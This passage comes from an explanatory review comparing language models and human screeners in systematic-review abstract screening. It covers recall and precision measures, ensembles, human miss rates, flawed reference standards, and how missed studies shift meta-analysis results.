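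Precision depends on prevalence. If Cao's recall and specificity held everywhere, precision would be 6% where one record in 100 is relevant, 47% at the 12% prevalence of *SESR-Eval*, and 77% in Sanghera's small set. A target of 50% precision would be unreasonable for most medical reviews, where a precision of 6% can still spare a team most of the reading. In *SESR-Eval*, a screener as good as Cao's would have come close to that target. The models fell short there because they missed relevant records, which the choice of target doesn't explain.

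The subject of the review probably explains some of the gap. Medical criteria often concern facts that an abstract states plainly, such as whether patients were randomly assigned to treatments. Criteria in software engineering more often require a judgement, such as whether a paper focuses on a topic or only mentions it. Huotala and colleagues found that models agreed closely on whether a paper was in English, but much less on whether it focused on a given topic. Even so, when Delgado-Chaves and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on three health reviews, 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review missed more than half of the relevant records.

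Some of the worst results trace back to the wording of one criterion. In a review about minimum viable products (MVPs), early versions of a product that a company releases to test demand, one inclusion criterion was that papers "do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs". The reviewers wanted to leave out hardware products, but read literally, the criterion leaves out software. Nine models screened this review and together missed 85% of its relevant records, and their agreement with one another on this criterion was barely above chance. When Huotala's team reworded the criterion and moved it to the exclusion list, agreement among the newer models rose from about 0.14 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on another criterion that the team moved in the same way fell from 0.74 to 0.13.

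A model usually has to find that a record meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion, so each added criterion is another chance to wrongly exclude a relevant record. If a review has seven criteria and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it keeps a relevant record only about 70% of the time. A model also can't judge some criteria from the abstract, such as the year of publication or the type of journal.

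Rewording the criteria helped only a little when Huotala and colleagues tried it on seven of the hardest reviews. They split long criteria, removed ones that can't be judged from an abstract, turned negative statements into positive ones and added definitions. The eight models missed an average of 95 of the 107 relevant records with the original criteria and 89 with the new ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, from 95 misses to 74. The Matthews coefficient barely changed, because the models also kept more irrelevant records.

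The benchmarks with high recall had the advantage of tuned prompts. Cao's team tuned its prompts on records from the collection it tested. Looareesuwan's team used five sample records per review, two of them eligible, and revised each prompt with the reviewers who had run the project. It left the samples out of the test, but the reviewers already knew how the review had turned out and which parts of the criteria had caused trouble. A team starting a new review would know less. *SESR-Eval* used one template for all 24 reviews, which is closer to what a team gets if it pastes in its criteria without tuning the prompt.

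Results also depend on how the models handle doubtful records. Looareesuwan and colleagues told the models to assume that anything missing from the abstract might be in the full text, and to exclude a record only if it clearly contradicted the criteria. Behrouzian and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Huotala and colleagues, tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that both did better when they had to exclude doubtful records at once than when they could label them "unsure". These results need not conflict, because an "unsure" label protects recall if a person then reads the record, and the models may use the label badly.

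Researchers also differ in how they treat failed answers. Sanghera's team counted them as "include". Sciurti's team gave them a rating of 0, which excludes the record. Llama and Gemma failed on 0.1% to 0.3% of records. In a review with 21,116 records, 0.3% is about 63 records, more than twice the 25 studies in the finished review. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues left unclassified records out of their results. Madeyski and colleagues recommend counting them as kept, since in a real review a person would have to look at them.

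The same model with the same prompt doesn't always give the same answer. When Oami and colleagues ran each model three times, between 95.9% and 98.9% of the decisions agreed. Even the lowest disagreement rate, 1.1%, would affect 110 of 10,000 records, which is more than the number of relevant records in the running example. Few of the changes in the sepsis test involved studies in the finished evidence. Sanghera and colleagues measured agreement between runs with kappa, which allows for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The median over reviews was between 0.87 and 1 for every model, but GPT-3.5 dropped to 0.49 on one review. GPT-3.5 was the model with perfect recall, so its recall might have been lower on a second run.

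Finally, a model's training data may contain the published review, along with its list of included studies. Adam and colleagues avoided this by choosing reviews that appeared after their models' training data ended. Sanghera's reviews appeared in August 2023, and by Adam's account the training data of Llama 3 70B extend to December 2023, which could therefore include them. Oami and colleagues couldn't rule out overlap, but all four of their models came out before the sepsis guideline did, so the training data probably didn't contain the final version. Overlap is a poor explanation for the gap between the benchmarks, because the models did badly on the *SESR-Eval* reviews even though these date from 2023 or earlier and their screening decisions were online.

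### Scores that hide missed studies

A model can get a respectable benchmark score while missing most of the relevant studies. Accuracy is the best-known measure with this flaw, but Madeyski and colleagues show that better measures can have it too. Their example comes from the largest of the three reviews that Delgado-Chaves and colleagues used, in which 172 of about 4,500 records are relevant.

| | Llama 3 Athene 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
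|---|---|---|
| Relevant records found | 47 | 82 |
| Relevant records missed | 125 | 90 |
| Irrelevant records kept | 82 | 281 |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 91.8% |
| Precision | 36% | 23% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weighted Matthews coefficient | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The model that missed 125 relevant records has higher accuracy and precision, but the two models score equally on the Matthews coefficient, which weights both kinds of error the same (swapping *FP* and *FN* in the formula doesn't change the result). For a review team, the smaller model is clearly the better choice because it found 35 more relevant studies while including 199 more irrelevant records, or about six for each additional study.

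Madeyski and colleagues propose the weighted version, which counts each false exclusion as ten errors. When they applied it to the *SESR-Eval* results, it picked a different model from the ordinary coefficient in 55% of the reviews where they could compare the two. The gap was widest in a review with 9,695 records, where the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant records, the model with the best ordinary coefficient missed 43.9%, and the model with the best weighted coefficient missed 5.8%. The weight of ten is a judgement, but in the reviews where the choice of model changed, a weight of about 2.7 was typically enough to change it, and seven always was.

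Readers can avoid this problem if a paper reports the four counts, because they can calculate all of these measures from them. Only seven of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined reported the counts.

### Keeping a record if any model would keep it

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, so one model may catch a study that another misses. Recall is best protected by keeping every record that at least one model would include, because a relevant record is then lost only if every model rejects it. This rule also keeps more irrelevant records, since a single mistaken "include" is enough to send a record to a human reviewer.

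Sanghera and colleagues tried this with pairs of models, and with a model and a person. In the set of 800 records, 66 pairs had perfect recall, with a precision of at most 45.8%. Pairing probably contributed little to this result. Every pair that reached 45.8% included GPT-3.5 with the heavy prompt, which had found all the relevant records alone. Under this rule, a partner can only add records, so it could not have improved GPT-3.5's recall or precision. Ten different partners and one of the three people gave exactly the same precision, which suggests that they added no records. The number of pairs with perfect recall also fits this explanation. If two GPT-3.5 prompts had perfect recall, pairing each with three people and with five other models under each of six prompts would give exactly 66 pairs.

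A precision of 45.8% means that GPT-3.5 kept about 592 of the 800 records, including 321 of the 529 irrelevant ones. If it kept the same share of irrelevant records in the full search results, people would read roughly 73,000 of the 119,695 records. When Sanghera's team ran pairs of models on the full set, precision was between 0.3% and 13.9%. The team couldn't pair a model with a person on the full set because the three people had screened only the 800 records.

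Oami and colleagues report a more typical trade-off between finding relevant records and excluding irrelevant ones. For one sepsis question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro together found 69 (99%) of the 70 records that were relevant by the abstract standard, but also kept about 1,280 of the 4,256 irrelevant records. For another question, Claude and GPT-4o together found 94% of 112 relevant records and kept about 1,330 irrelevant ones. Both models rejected the other seven relevant records.

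Shared misses like those seven limit what an ensemble can do. If two models each missed 20% of relevant records independently, together they would miss only 4%. But models are trained on much of the same text and tend to misapply the same badly written criteria. Huotala and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed strongly in their decisions even though they missed around half of the relevant records. Most of this agreement concerns plainly irrelevant records, so it doesn't show exactly how many misses the models share, but it does mean that a second model will catch fewer of the first one's misses than the 4% figure implies.

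A majority vote should leave fewer records to screen by hand than keeping every record that any model includes, but the result depends on which models vote. In Sciurti's bacterium review, Llama kept about 87% of the irrelevant records and almost all the relevant ones, so most records needed only one more vote, from either GPT-4o mini or Gemma, to reach a majority of the three models.

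## How often human screeners miss relevant studies

Most benchmarks treat human screening decisions as correct, but people also miss relevant studies. In published measurements, a single screener typically misses 5% to 22% of them. Two screeners who each read every record miss far fewer, provided that a record stays in whenever either of them accepts it.

### One screener and two on the same abstracts

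The best measurement comes from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They recruited 280 participants from 60 countries through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers help to screen research. They randomly assigned 159 participants to a drug topic and 121 to a public health topic, and gave each person 100 abstracts. After a training exercise, the participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. Gartlehner and colleagues used two published reviews as the reference standard.

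Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies (95% confidence interval 8.8% to 19.4%), and pairs missed 2.5% (1.2% to 4.9%). Specificity fell from 79.2% with one screener to 68.7% with two, as one would expect if a record goes forward whenever either screener keeps it.

If each person misses 13% of relevant records independently, both miss the same one 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time. The measured loss was 2.5%, half as much again. The difference arises when some abstracts are harder than others. If *m* is the share of screeners who miss a given record, the average loss for a pair is

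$$\overline{m^2} = \bar{m}^2 + \text{Var}(m)$$

so any variation in difficulty adds to the loss. Suppose that, of 100 relevant abstracts, 95 are each missed by 11.5% of screeners and the other five by half of them. Single screeners then miss 13.4% and pairs 2.5%, exactly as in the trial, and the five hard abstracts account for half of what pairs lose. A third screener would reduce the loss to 0.8%, not the 0.2% that independence predicts.

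The trial alone can't prove that errors were shared, because the interval for pairs (1.2% to 4.9% missed) includes 1.7%, the rate expected if screeners made errors independently. Colleagues on a real team probably share more errors than these volunteers did, since they may have agreed on a misreading of a criterion before they started.

Handbooks that recommend two screeners mostly rely on a much older study. Edwards, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews*, divided 22,571 records among four reviewers so that two people read each record and every reviewer was paired with each of the others. Of the 301 records that at least one reviewer kept, the team obtained full reports for 273 and checked which were eligible. Single reviewers missed an average of 8% of the eligible reports (range 0 to 24%), while pairs missed 0 to 1%.

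The figure for pairs is uncertain because the team fetched only reports that at least one reviewer had kept. Eligible reports that both had rejected could not enter the reference standard, so the team had to estimate their number from the overlap between the reviewers' finds. In one set of records, both reviewers found the same 18 eligible reports, one found five more, and the other found one more. If their errors were independent, the expected number that both missed is 5 × 1 / 18, or about 0.3 of a report. If they tended to miss the same reports, the true number would be higher.

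Edwards and colleagues found that 81% of reports were eligible when both reviewers had kept the record, compared with 22% when only one had. A team that dropped every record its reviewers disagreed on would therefore have lost eligible trials.

### How much screeners differ

Averages hide large differences between reviewers. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) gathered 23 single screenings, 12 of them from the Edwards study, by nine reviewers. The median share of relevant studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience.

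The 58% miss rate came from a reviewer who missed 11 of 19 relevant studies in one review. The same person missed 7 of 36 in a second review and 3 of 18 in a third. A colleague who read the same records missed 2, 2 and 0. The first reviewer had over two years of screening experience and was "less experienced" only relative to the colleague. With only three people in the group, nobody can tell whether the misses reflect less experience or one unusually poor screener. Both reviewers did best on the review with the narrowest question, which suggests that vague criteria also cause misses.

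Professionals can do worse than the volunteers in the trial. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues, 2019), five teams of professional reviewers screened the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression. The relevant records were the 42 trials in the finished review. One person per team screened most of the records alone, and recall averaged 78%, ranging from 65% to 89%. The topic was broad, covering drugs, psychotherapies, exercise and acupuncture, and some abstracts were hard to understand.

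Pairs of screeners in that study also missed relevant trials. Each team screened 300 records in pairs, settling disagreements by discussion or through a third reviewer. Across these sets, the pairs wrongly excluded five of the 66 relevant records, or about 8%. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the observed rate is three times that in the crowd trial.

Records from live reviews give similar results. The workshop slides *How to Use Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) Models as Reliable Second Screeners* (Vembye, 2026) report an average recall of 78% for student assistants and 88% for researchers in the same Danish group. Researchers at Norway's public health institute averaged 84%. Volunteers on Cochrane Crowd found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%) for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review. They did better in *Crowdsourcing the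 identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, rejecting four of 109 included studies. The researchers on the anxiety review attribute their lower figure to complicated criteria and a training module with only five practice records.

Software can also find relevant studies that human screeners missed. In *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)*, by Mohan, Chen and Block (2026), two researchers screened 32,000 records on social touch between people and robots. Each screened a separate 16,000, and together they kept 340. Four small language models then screened the same records and unanimously selected 510 that the researchers had excluded. The researchers reread those 510 and decided that 39 should have gone to full-text reading, which is 10.3% of the new total of 379.

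That is a minimum, because nobody reread the other excluded records. The unanimous vote had caught only 144 of the 340 records that the researchers kept, or 42%. If it caught the same share of the relevant records they missed, they missed about 92, and their recall was about 79%. Recall would be lower still if people and models tend to overlook the same abstracts. But the researchers knew that four models had picked out the 510 records, which may have made them more lenient.

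### What the 10.76% error rate measures

The largest study of human screening, *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020), analysed 25 reviews from one American centre, with 139,467 citations and 86 reviewers. It found a total error rate of 10.76%, which is easy to mistake for a miss rate.

Wang and colleagues counted an error whenever one reviewer's decision on an abstract differed from the final list of included studies. An error was either a false exclusion, where the reviewer rejected an abstract whose study was later included, or a false inclusion, where the reviewer kept an abstract whose study the team later rejected on full text. False inclusions counted as errors even though reviewers should usually keep a doubtful abstract. The error rate was the total of both kinds divided by the number of abstract decisions,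 two per citation.

Their other figures show that most of these errors were false inclusions. Abstract screening kept 18.07% of citations, and the finished reviews included 5.48%. Either reviewer could send a record forward, so at least one of the two must have kept every study on the final list. At most one decision in two on those studies was therefore wrong, which limits false exclusions to 2.74% of all decisions. The remaining 8.02 points of the 10.76, about three quarters, must be false inclusions. (The figures are averages over reviews, so these limits are approximate.)

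The total error rate is compatible with almost any miss rate between 0 and 50% for a single reviewer. A reviewer who rejected every abstract would miss every relevant study but have an error rate of 5.48%, half that of the real reviewers.

In an earlier conference abstract from the same project, *Accuracy of study selection in systematic reviews*, Wang, O'Blenis and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the same 10.76%, with the same confidence interval, the false exclusion rate. They give 12.59% as the false inclusion rate, which is the 18.07% kept at the abstract stage minus the 5.48% finally included.

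The preprint *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening* applies Wang's method to abstract and full-text screening by people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The overall error rate was 3.51% (95% confidence interval 0.42% to 6.60%). It was 0.15% for full-text decisions and 1.13% for AI-assisted methods, but the interval for AI-assisted methods (0 to 9.38%) is too wide to conclude that AI assistance reduced errors.

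A low total error rate, like high accuracy, means little when few records are relevant. The preprint's false exclusion rate of 10.89% (4.43% to 17.35%) is more useful. It is three times the total error rate, so it is presumably a share of relevant records rather than of all decisions. If so, it is consistent with the 8% and 13% that Edwards and Gartlehner measured for single screeners, and its closeness to Wang's 10.76% is a coincidence.

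### Comparing people with models fairly

In a fair comparison, people and models screen the same records, using the same definition of relevant and the same workflow. Many comparisons use different records. Elicit, a company that sells screening software, compares its model's 97% recall and 93% specificity with 98% recall and 69% specificity for pairs of human reviewers. The human figures match those of the crowd trial after rounding. The model would look better than it is if Elicit's test records were easier than the trial's abstracts, and worse if they were harder.

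The definition of "relevant" matters just as much. The same answers can score far higher against the final review than against abstract decisions, as GPT-5's did on Godhwani and Benrimoh's smaller review. Comparing a model's score on one standard with a person's score on the other would therefore be unfair.

"Dual screening" can refer to several workflows. The table uses the crowd trial's figures, on the assumption that its pairs kept a record if either person did. The last row is calculated from the first two.

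| Workflow | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Two people, keep if either would | 97.5% | 68.7% |
| Two people, keep only if both would | 75.7% | 89.7% |

Pairs who settle disagreements by discussion should fall between the last two rows, depending on how often the person who was right prevails. A pair can therefore miss more studies than a single screener.

The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* meets more of these conditions than most. It compares otto-SR, a screening system built on language models, with graduate-level researchers on the same 32,357 citations from five reviews. It scores both against the decisions the original reviews made after full-text screening. Recall was 96.7% for the system and 81.7% for the researchers. Specificity was almost equal, at 97.9% and 98.1%, so the system's higher recall did not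 come merely from keeping more records.

In a conference abstract with the same title, Cao (2026) describes the human screening as a dual workflow. A recall of 81.7% is low if either person can keep a record, but plausible if both must agree to keep it. The researchers' high specificity also suggests a much stricter process than the crowd's abstract screening, perhaps because it included full texts. The result is therefore good evidence that the system beat those researchers, but weaker evidence that it would beat a pair told to keep anything doubtful. The best human recall in the test by Sanghera and colleagues, 77.5%, calls for the same caution because it came from one non-specialist working alone.

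When a model replaces only the second screener, finding the studies the first screener missed matters more than its overall recall. The 2019 study tested this with DistillerAI, a commercial tool that was trained on the 300 records each team had screened in pairs. The tool used a simple word-based classifier, not a language model. The tool and one person then screened the remaining records separately, and a second person resolved any disagreements.

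DistillerAI alone found 14% of the relevant studies. A single screener working with it found 78%, the same as a single screener working without it. Across the five teams, the single screeners had missed 32 relevant records, and adding the tool recovered one of them. The tool's decisions also differed from the screener's on 5% to 10% of records, and someone else had to spend time on each. Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues later calculated that a slightly lower threshold would have brought the tool's recall close to 100%, but it would then have kept about 65% of all abstracts.

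The small models that Mohan and colleagues used had a recall of only 42% as a group, but they found 39 records that people had missed. Recovering them required rereading 510 abstracts, or about 13 per record. At 30 seconds per abstract, that takes a little over four hours, compared with about 267 hours for a second person to read all 32,000.

### When the reference standard is wrong

If human screeners' decisions are the reference standard, their recall is 100% by definition. A model can at best equal that recall, and any relevant record it finds that the screeners missed counts as a false inclusion. Relevant records missed by both the screeners and the model count as correct exclusions.

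These errors can even cause a worse model to rank first. Suppose 100 records are truly relevant, and the people who set the reference standard found 90 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 90 that people found | 85 | 80 |
| Found among the 10 that people missed | 0 | 10 |
| Recall as measured | 94% | 89% |
| True recall | 85% | 90% |

Model A looks better because it misses the same difficult records as people. Model B finds ten more relevant records, but the benchmark counts them as false positives, which lowers Model B's measured precision.

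When otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original reviews had 64. People checked every discrepancy. Some of the extra 50 may have appeared after the original searches, so they may not all be human misses. *The hunt for the last relevant paper* (van de Schoot, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for studies on post-traumatic stress in which AI-assisted methods contributed ten of the 126 relevant studies. The team thinks traditional methods would probably have missed those ten, some of which lacked the usual keywords. Part of that gain came from wider searching rather than better screening.

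A model's measured recall falls when it correctly rejects a record that the reference standard wrongly includes. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, two reviewers reconsidered records where all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had contradicted the original human label. They changed five from "include" to "exclude", leaving 93 relevant records. A model that had rejected those five and kept the other 93 would have had 95% recall under the old labels and 100% under the new ones.

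This kind of correction favours the models. The reviewers saw the models' answers and reopened only cases where a model disagreed with the label. If a person and a model had made the same mistake, the label stayed wrong. A fairer check would also include a random sample of records on which everyone agreed, judged by people who don't know the earlier decisions. Without that sample, a relevant record that everyone rejected goes undetected, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* has the same limitation, because its reference standard was the combined set of studies found by the three people it was testing.

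Faulty human labels explain only some of the errors counted against models. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested a commercial system on 160 abstracts and found 29 errors, 23 of them on abstracts where the human reviewers had agreed with each other. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, classified the causes of 108 disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews and attributed five to human error. People had wrongly kept a paper in four of those cases and wrongly rejected one in the fifth.

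### Is matching people good enough?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool with a human-like error rate could replace one of two screeners. They argue that review teams already rely on fallible people, so demanding perfection from software would hold it to a standard that current practice doesn't meet. *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners* (Vembye, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a benchmark based on typical human performance. In three large experiments on psychology reviews, OpenAI's models matched or exceeded that benchmark.

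Vembye recommends using a model as a second screener in high-quality reviews only if its recall is above 75%. If a researcher misses 11.9% of relevant records, the average in Vembye's group, and a model independently misses 25%, together they miss 3.0%. A researcher and a student assistant would miss 2.6%. As the only screener, the same model would miss 25% of relevant records, ten times the share missed by the pairs in the crowd trial.

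The calculation assumes that the two screeners' errors are independent. In the DistillerAI study, the person also found almost every study that the tool found, so the tool added very little. A team that wants to use a model as its second screener should therefore measure the recall of the person and the model together, because a threshold for the model alone doesn't guarantee high combined recall.

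Agreement between screeners is a poor substitute for recall. *Inter-reviewer reliability of human literature reviewing* (Hanegraaf, Wondimu and colleagues, 2024) found an average kappa of 0.82 for abstract screening in the 12 reviews that reported it, and suggests that machine-assisted reviews should at least match the agreement between human reviewers. In the running example, two screeners who each keep 100 of the 10,000 records, 82 of them in common, have a kappa of 0.82. Their kappa would still be 0.82 if both had missed half of the relevant records.

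*Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* sets a stricter standard, requiring 99% recall before a model can replace human screening. It finds that several methods exceed 95% but none consistently reaches 99%. The pairs in the crowd trial, at 97.5%, would also fall short of that. Few single reviews have the 299 relevant records needed to test for 99% recall.

A better reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person is that its errors may repeat across reviews. Suppose ten reviews should all include the same trial, and each has a single human screener who misses 13% of relevant records at random. On average, one or two of the reviews will miss the trial, and the chance that all ten do is less than one in 500 million. If all ten teams use the same model and it misclassifies the trial's abstract, all ten reviews could miss the trial. The model's average recall might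 still be 87%, the same as the human screeners', but a reader comparing the reviews would have little chance of noticing that the trial was missing.

Mäntylä and colleagues give examples of errors that would repeat in this way. In a review of time pressure in software development, a model did not count security audits or user interface design as development work. In another, it treated a truck manufacturer as outside the software industry, although the researcher counted any company that develops software. A model that applies a term too narrowly can exclude every study of that kind.

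Human errors are also partly systematic. Mohan and colleagues cite work on therapeutic robots whose title and abstract never mention social touch. An expert would recognise it as relevant, but newcomers would probably all miss it. People also change how they apply the criteria as they screen. A model judges each abstract separately, as *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* points out, so its earlier decisions can't affect its later ones.

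Consistent errors are also easier to correct once someone finds them, because a team can reword the criterion and run all the records again. Ten teams also won't make identical mistakes if they use different models, prompts and criteria. The comparisons of people and models described here measure recall one review at a time, so they can't show how often several reviews would miss the same study.

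## Whether missed studies change a review's conclusions

Missing one of ten relevant studies may or may not change a review's conclusion. Recall is 90% either way because it counts every study equally. The effect on the conclusion depends on what the missing study found and how much other evidence there is.

### One missing trial in ten

Many reviews combine their results by meta-analysis, a weighted average in which precise studies count for more. If study *i* estimates an effect *y*<sub>i</sub> with standard error *s*<sub>i</sub>, a measure of chance error, the simplest version gives

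$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum y_i/s_i^2}{\sum 1/s_i^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/s_i^2}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

Suppose ten trials compare a drug with a placebo. Each reports the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is the risk of dying with the drug divided by the risk without it. Zero means no effect, and a negative number means the drug helps. The result is −0.10 in eight trials and −0.30 in the other two, each with a standard error of 0.2. The average is −0.14, or about a 13% lower risk of death.

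| Trials missed | Recall | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.02 | Yes |
| One that found −0.10 | 90% | −0.14 | −0.28 to −0.01 | Yes |
| One that found −0.30 | 90% | −0.12 | −0.25 to +0.01 | No |
| Both that found −0.30 | 80% | −0.10 | −0.24 to +0.04 | No |
| All eight that found −0.10 | 20% | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 | Yes |

In the third row, the interval includes zero, so the result is no longer statistically significant, although the estimated benefit has barely changed (from 13% to about 12%). In the last row, the result is still significant with only two trials left, but the estimated effect has more than doubled. Checking only for significance would therefore flag the small error in the third row and miss the much larger one in the last row.

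### Random losses and biased losses

Losing studies at random mainly reduces precision. It can still change a single review's conclusion, as in the third row, but the shifts cancel out over many reviews. If the studies are equally precise, the confidence interval's width is multiplied by one over the square root of recall, so it grows by about 5% at 90% recall and 20% at 70%. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* that this width is critical in reviews of whether a new treatment is as good as an old one.

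Losing studies because they are unusual also biases the average. If a share *m* of the evidence is missing, the pooled effect moves by *m* times the difference between the average of the studies found and the average of those missed. Having more studies doesn't reduce this error. With 1,000 trials in the same proportions as in the example, a team that missed all 200 trials with an effect of −0.30 would report a narrow interval, −0.11 to −0.09, that excludes the true average of −0.14.

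Records with no abstract or with unusual vocabulary can rank low, and the results of those studies may not be typical. In *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a ranking picks out unrepresentative studies. They replayed the screening for 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, once in the order chosen by an active-learning program and once in random order, and updated 400 meta-analyses as relevant studies were found.

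After ten relevant studies had been found, estimates of a test's accuracy were about three percentage points from the final ones, whether the candidates were screened in ranked or random order. The accuracy measure combined sensitivity (the share of ill people the test detects) and specificity. Finding ten studies required screening 4% of the candidates in ranked order and 54% in random order. The studies at the top of the ranking were therefore about as representative as a random sample, though a small bias could go unnoticed within a three-point error. The ranking came from a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, so the result may not hold for a language model.

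*Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2020) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers tested Abstrackr, a program that learns from screeners' decisions, on 802 studies that were included in 16 reviews but not used to train it. Abstrackr wrongly labelled 21% of the observational studies as irrelevant, compared with 9% of the trials. It also rejected 20% of the studies at low risk of bias, meaning those whose design was unlikely to distort their results, but only 12% of the others. The researchers used a convenience sample and didn't separate the effects of study design and study quality.

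Marshall's team found that the studies a quick search would miss tended to be weaker. Among studies not listed in PubMed, the main free database of medical papers, 73% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they concealed the next patient's treatment from recruiters, compared with 56% of those listed. The researchers note that if a result changes because weak trials drop out, the new result may be more accurate than the original. A team using Abstrackr could not count on this, because the program missed the better studies more often.

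Missed studies can also be among a review's most important. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* first screened 1,743 records using a fixed set of rules. A second, separately designed procedure gave different results for 250 records, and rechecking those recovered three eligible studies. The review describes two of the three as among its more consequential studies.

### Recalculating results with studies removed

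The largest test of this kind concerns shortcuts in searching, but the same arithmetic applies to screening errors. Marshall and colleagues took 2,512 Cochrane reviews whose primary outcome either happened to a patient or did not, and recalculated each meta-analysis without the studies that a given shortcut would lose. They compared odds ratios, a measure of effect similar to the risk ratio.

| Shortcut | Studies kept | Odds ratio changed by less than 5% | No data left | Significance changed, data remaining |
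|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search PubMed only | 89% | 81% | 4% | 3% |
| Drop trials with under 50 people | 77% | 68% | 10% | 3% |
| Drop trials with under 100 people | 52% | 46% | 25% | 6% |
| Search the last ten years only | 46% | 39% | 30% | 8% |
| Keep only the largest trial | 16% | 34% | 2% | 17% |

The first row is the closest to 90% recall. In about one in ten reviews, the odds ratio changed by at least 20% or no data remained. Results lost significance in 52 reviews and gained it in 14, and no significant effect reversed direction. The average change was close to zero, but Marshall's team acknowledges that opposite biases in different medical specialties could cancel out.

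Keeping only the largest trial left the result's statistical significance unchanged in 81% of reviews. Searching only the last ten years did so in 62%, even though it kept almost three times as many studies, because it left so many reviews with no data. A team would notice an outcome with no studies and could search further, but it would have no warning that an estimate had shifted. With only the largest trial, the odds ratio changed by 30% or more in a third of reviews.

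Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023) propose routinely testing screening software with this kind of comparison. In *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, they score a system by how close the review's results would be to the original ones if the team had only the studies the system found. They measure the size of the change and check whether the new estimate is inside the original confidence interval, whether it is too high or too low, whether it has changed direction, and whether it can be calculated.

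They first removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews of treatments, which had 824 outcomes in total. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

| Publications removed per review | Average recall | Outcomes that changed | Of these, outcomes with no data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 38 (5%) | 7 |
| 2 | 84% | 73 (9%) | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 117 (14%) | 43 |
| 5 | 63% | 200 (24%) | 80 |
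| 10 | 45% | 328 (40%) | 148 |

Outcomes changed more slowly than recall fell because each outcome uses only some of a review's studies. But about half of the outcomes rested on one or two studies, so losing a single study could leave an outcome with no data. After five removals, only about eight of the 743 outcomes that still had data had reversed direction.

Kusa and colleagues conclude that 95% recall doesn't ensure the same outcomes, since removing one publication per review changed 38 results even though 97% of the studies remained. Norman and colleagues conclude that 95% recall is enough for a diagnostic review's main meta-analysis, provided the ranking is unbiased, because the average error at that recall was 0.1 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because Kusa's team counted any change larger than a rounding error, while Norman's team measured how large the changes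 were. Norman's team also left out 954 of 1,354 meta-analyses because they had fewer than three studies in PubMed, and these are the most likely to lose all their data.

Scoring by outcomes also changes how software compares. Kusa and colleagues scored 28 rankings, mostly from a public competition, with each list cut off at 30%. When they sorted the rankings by effect on outcomes instead of by a standard measure of ranking quality, all but the top one changed position. They warn against training software to do well on this score, because a review's results are known only after it is finished and the software could be fitted to quirks of the old data.

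In Gates's test, a reviewer screened the records that Abstrackr labelled relevant, and a second person checked everything the reviewer or the program had rejected. Five of ten reviews missed no studies, and the other five missed between one and three each. Only one missed study had contributed to a meta-analysis of a primary outcome. That study, a trial in a review of antipsychotic drugs, appeared in eight of the 49 comparisons the researchers checked. Without it, one of the eight was no longer statistically significant. The estimated reduction in compulsions among autistic children fell from 1.53 points (95% interval 0.15 to 2.92) to 1.17 points (−0.36 to 2.70).

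*Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* traced the studies missed in six screening projects. In four, reference lists or trial registries would have led to the missed studies. In the other two, a statistician redid the meta-analyses and a colleague judged that the conclusions would have been the same.

### Asking the reviewers themselves

Recalculating a review's results can't show whether its authors would have written a different conclusion. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (2020), Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues put that question to the teams that wrote three Cochrane reviews. For each topic, three people separately did a quick version of the review, with a short search and one screener. The researchers then recalculated the main results from the studies each person had found and showed them to the Cochrane teams.

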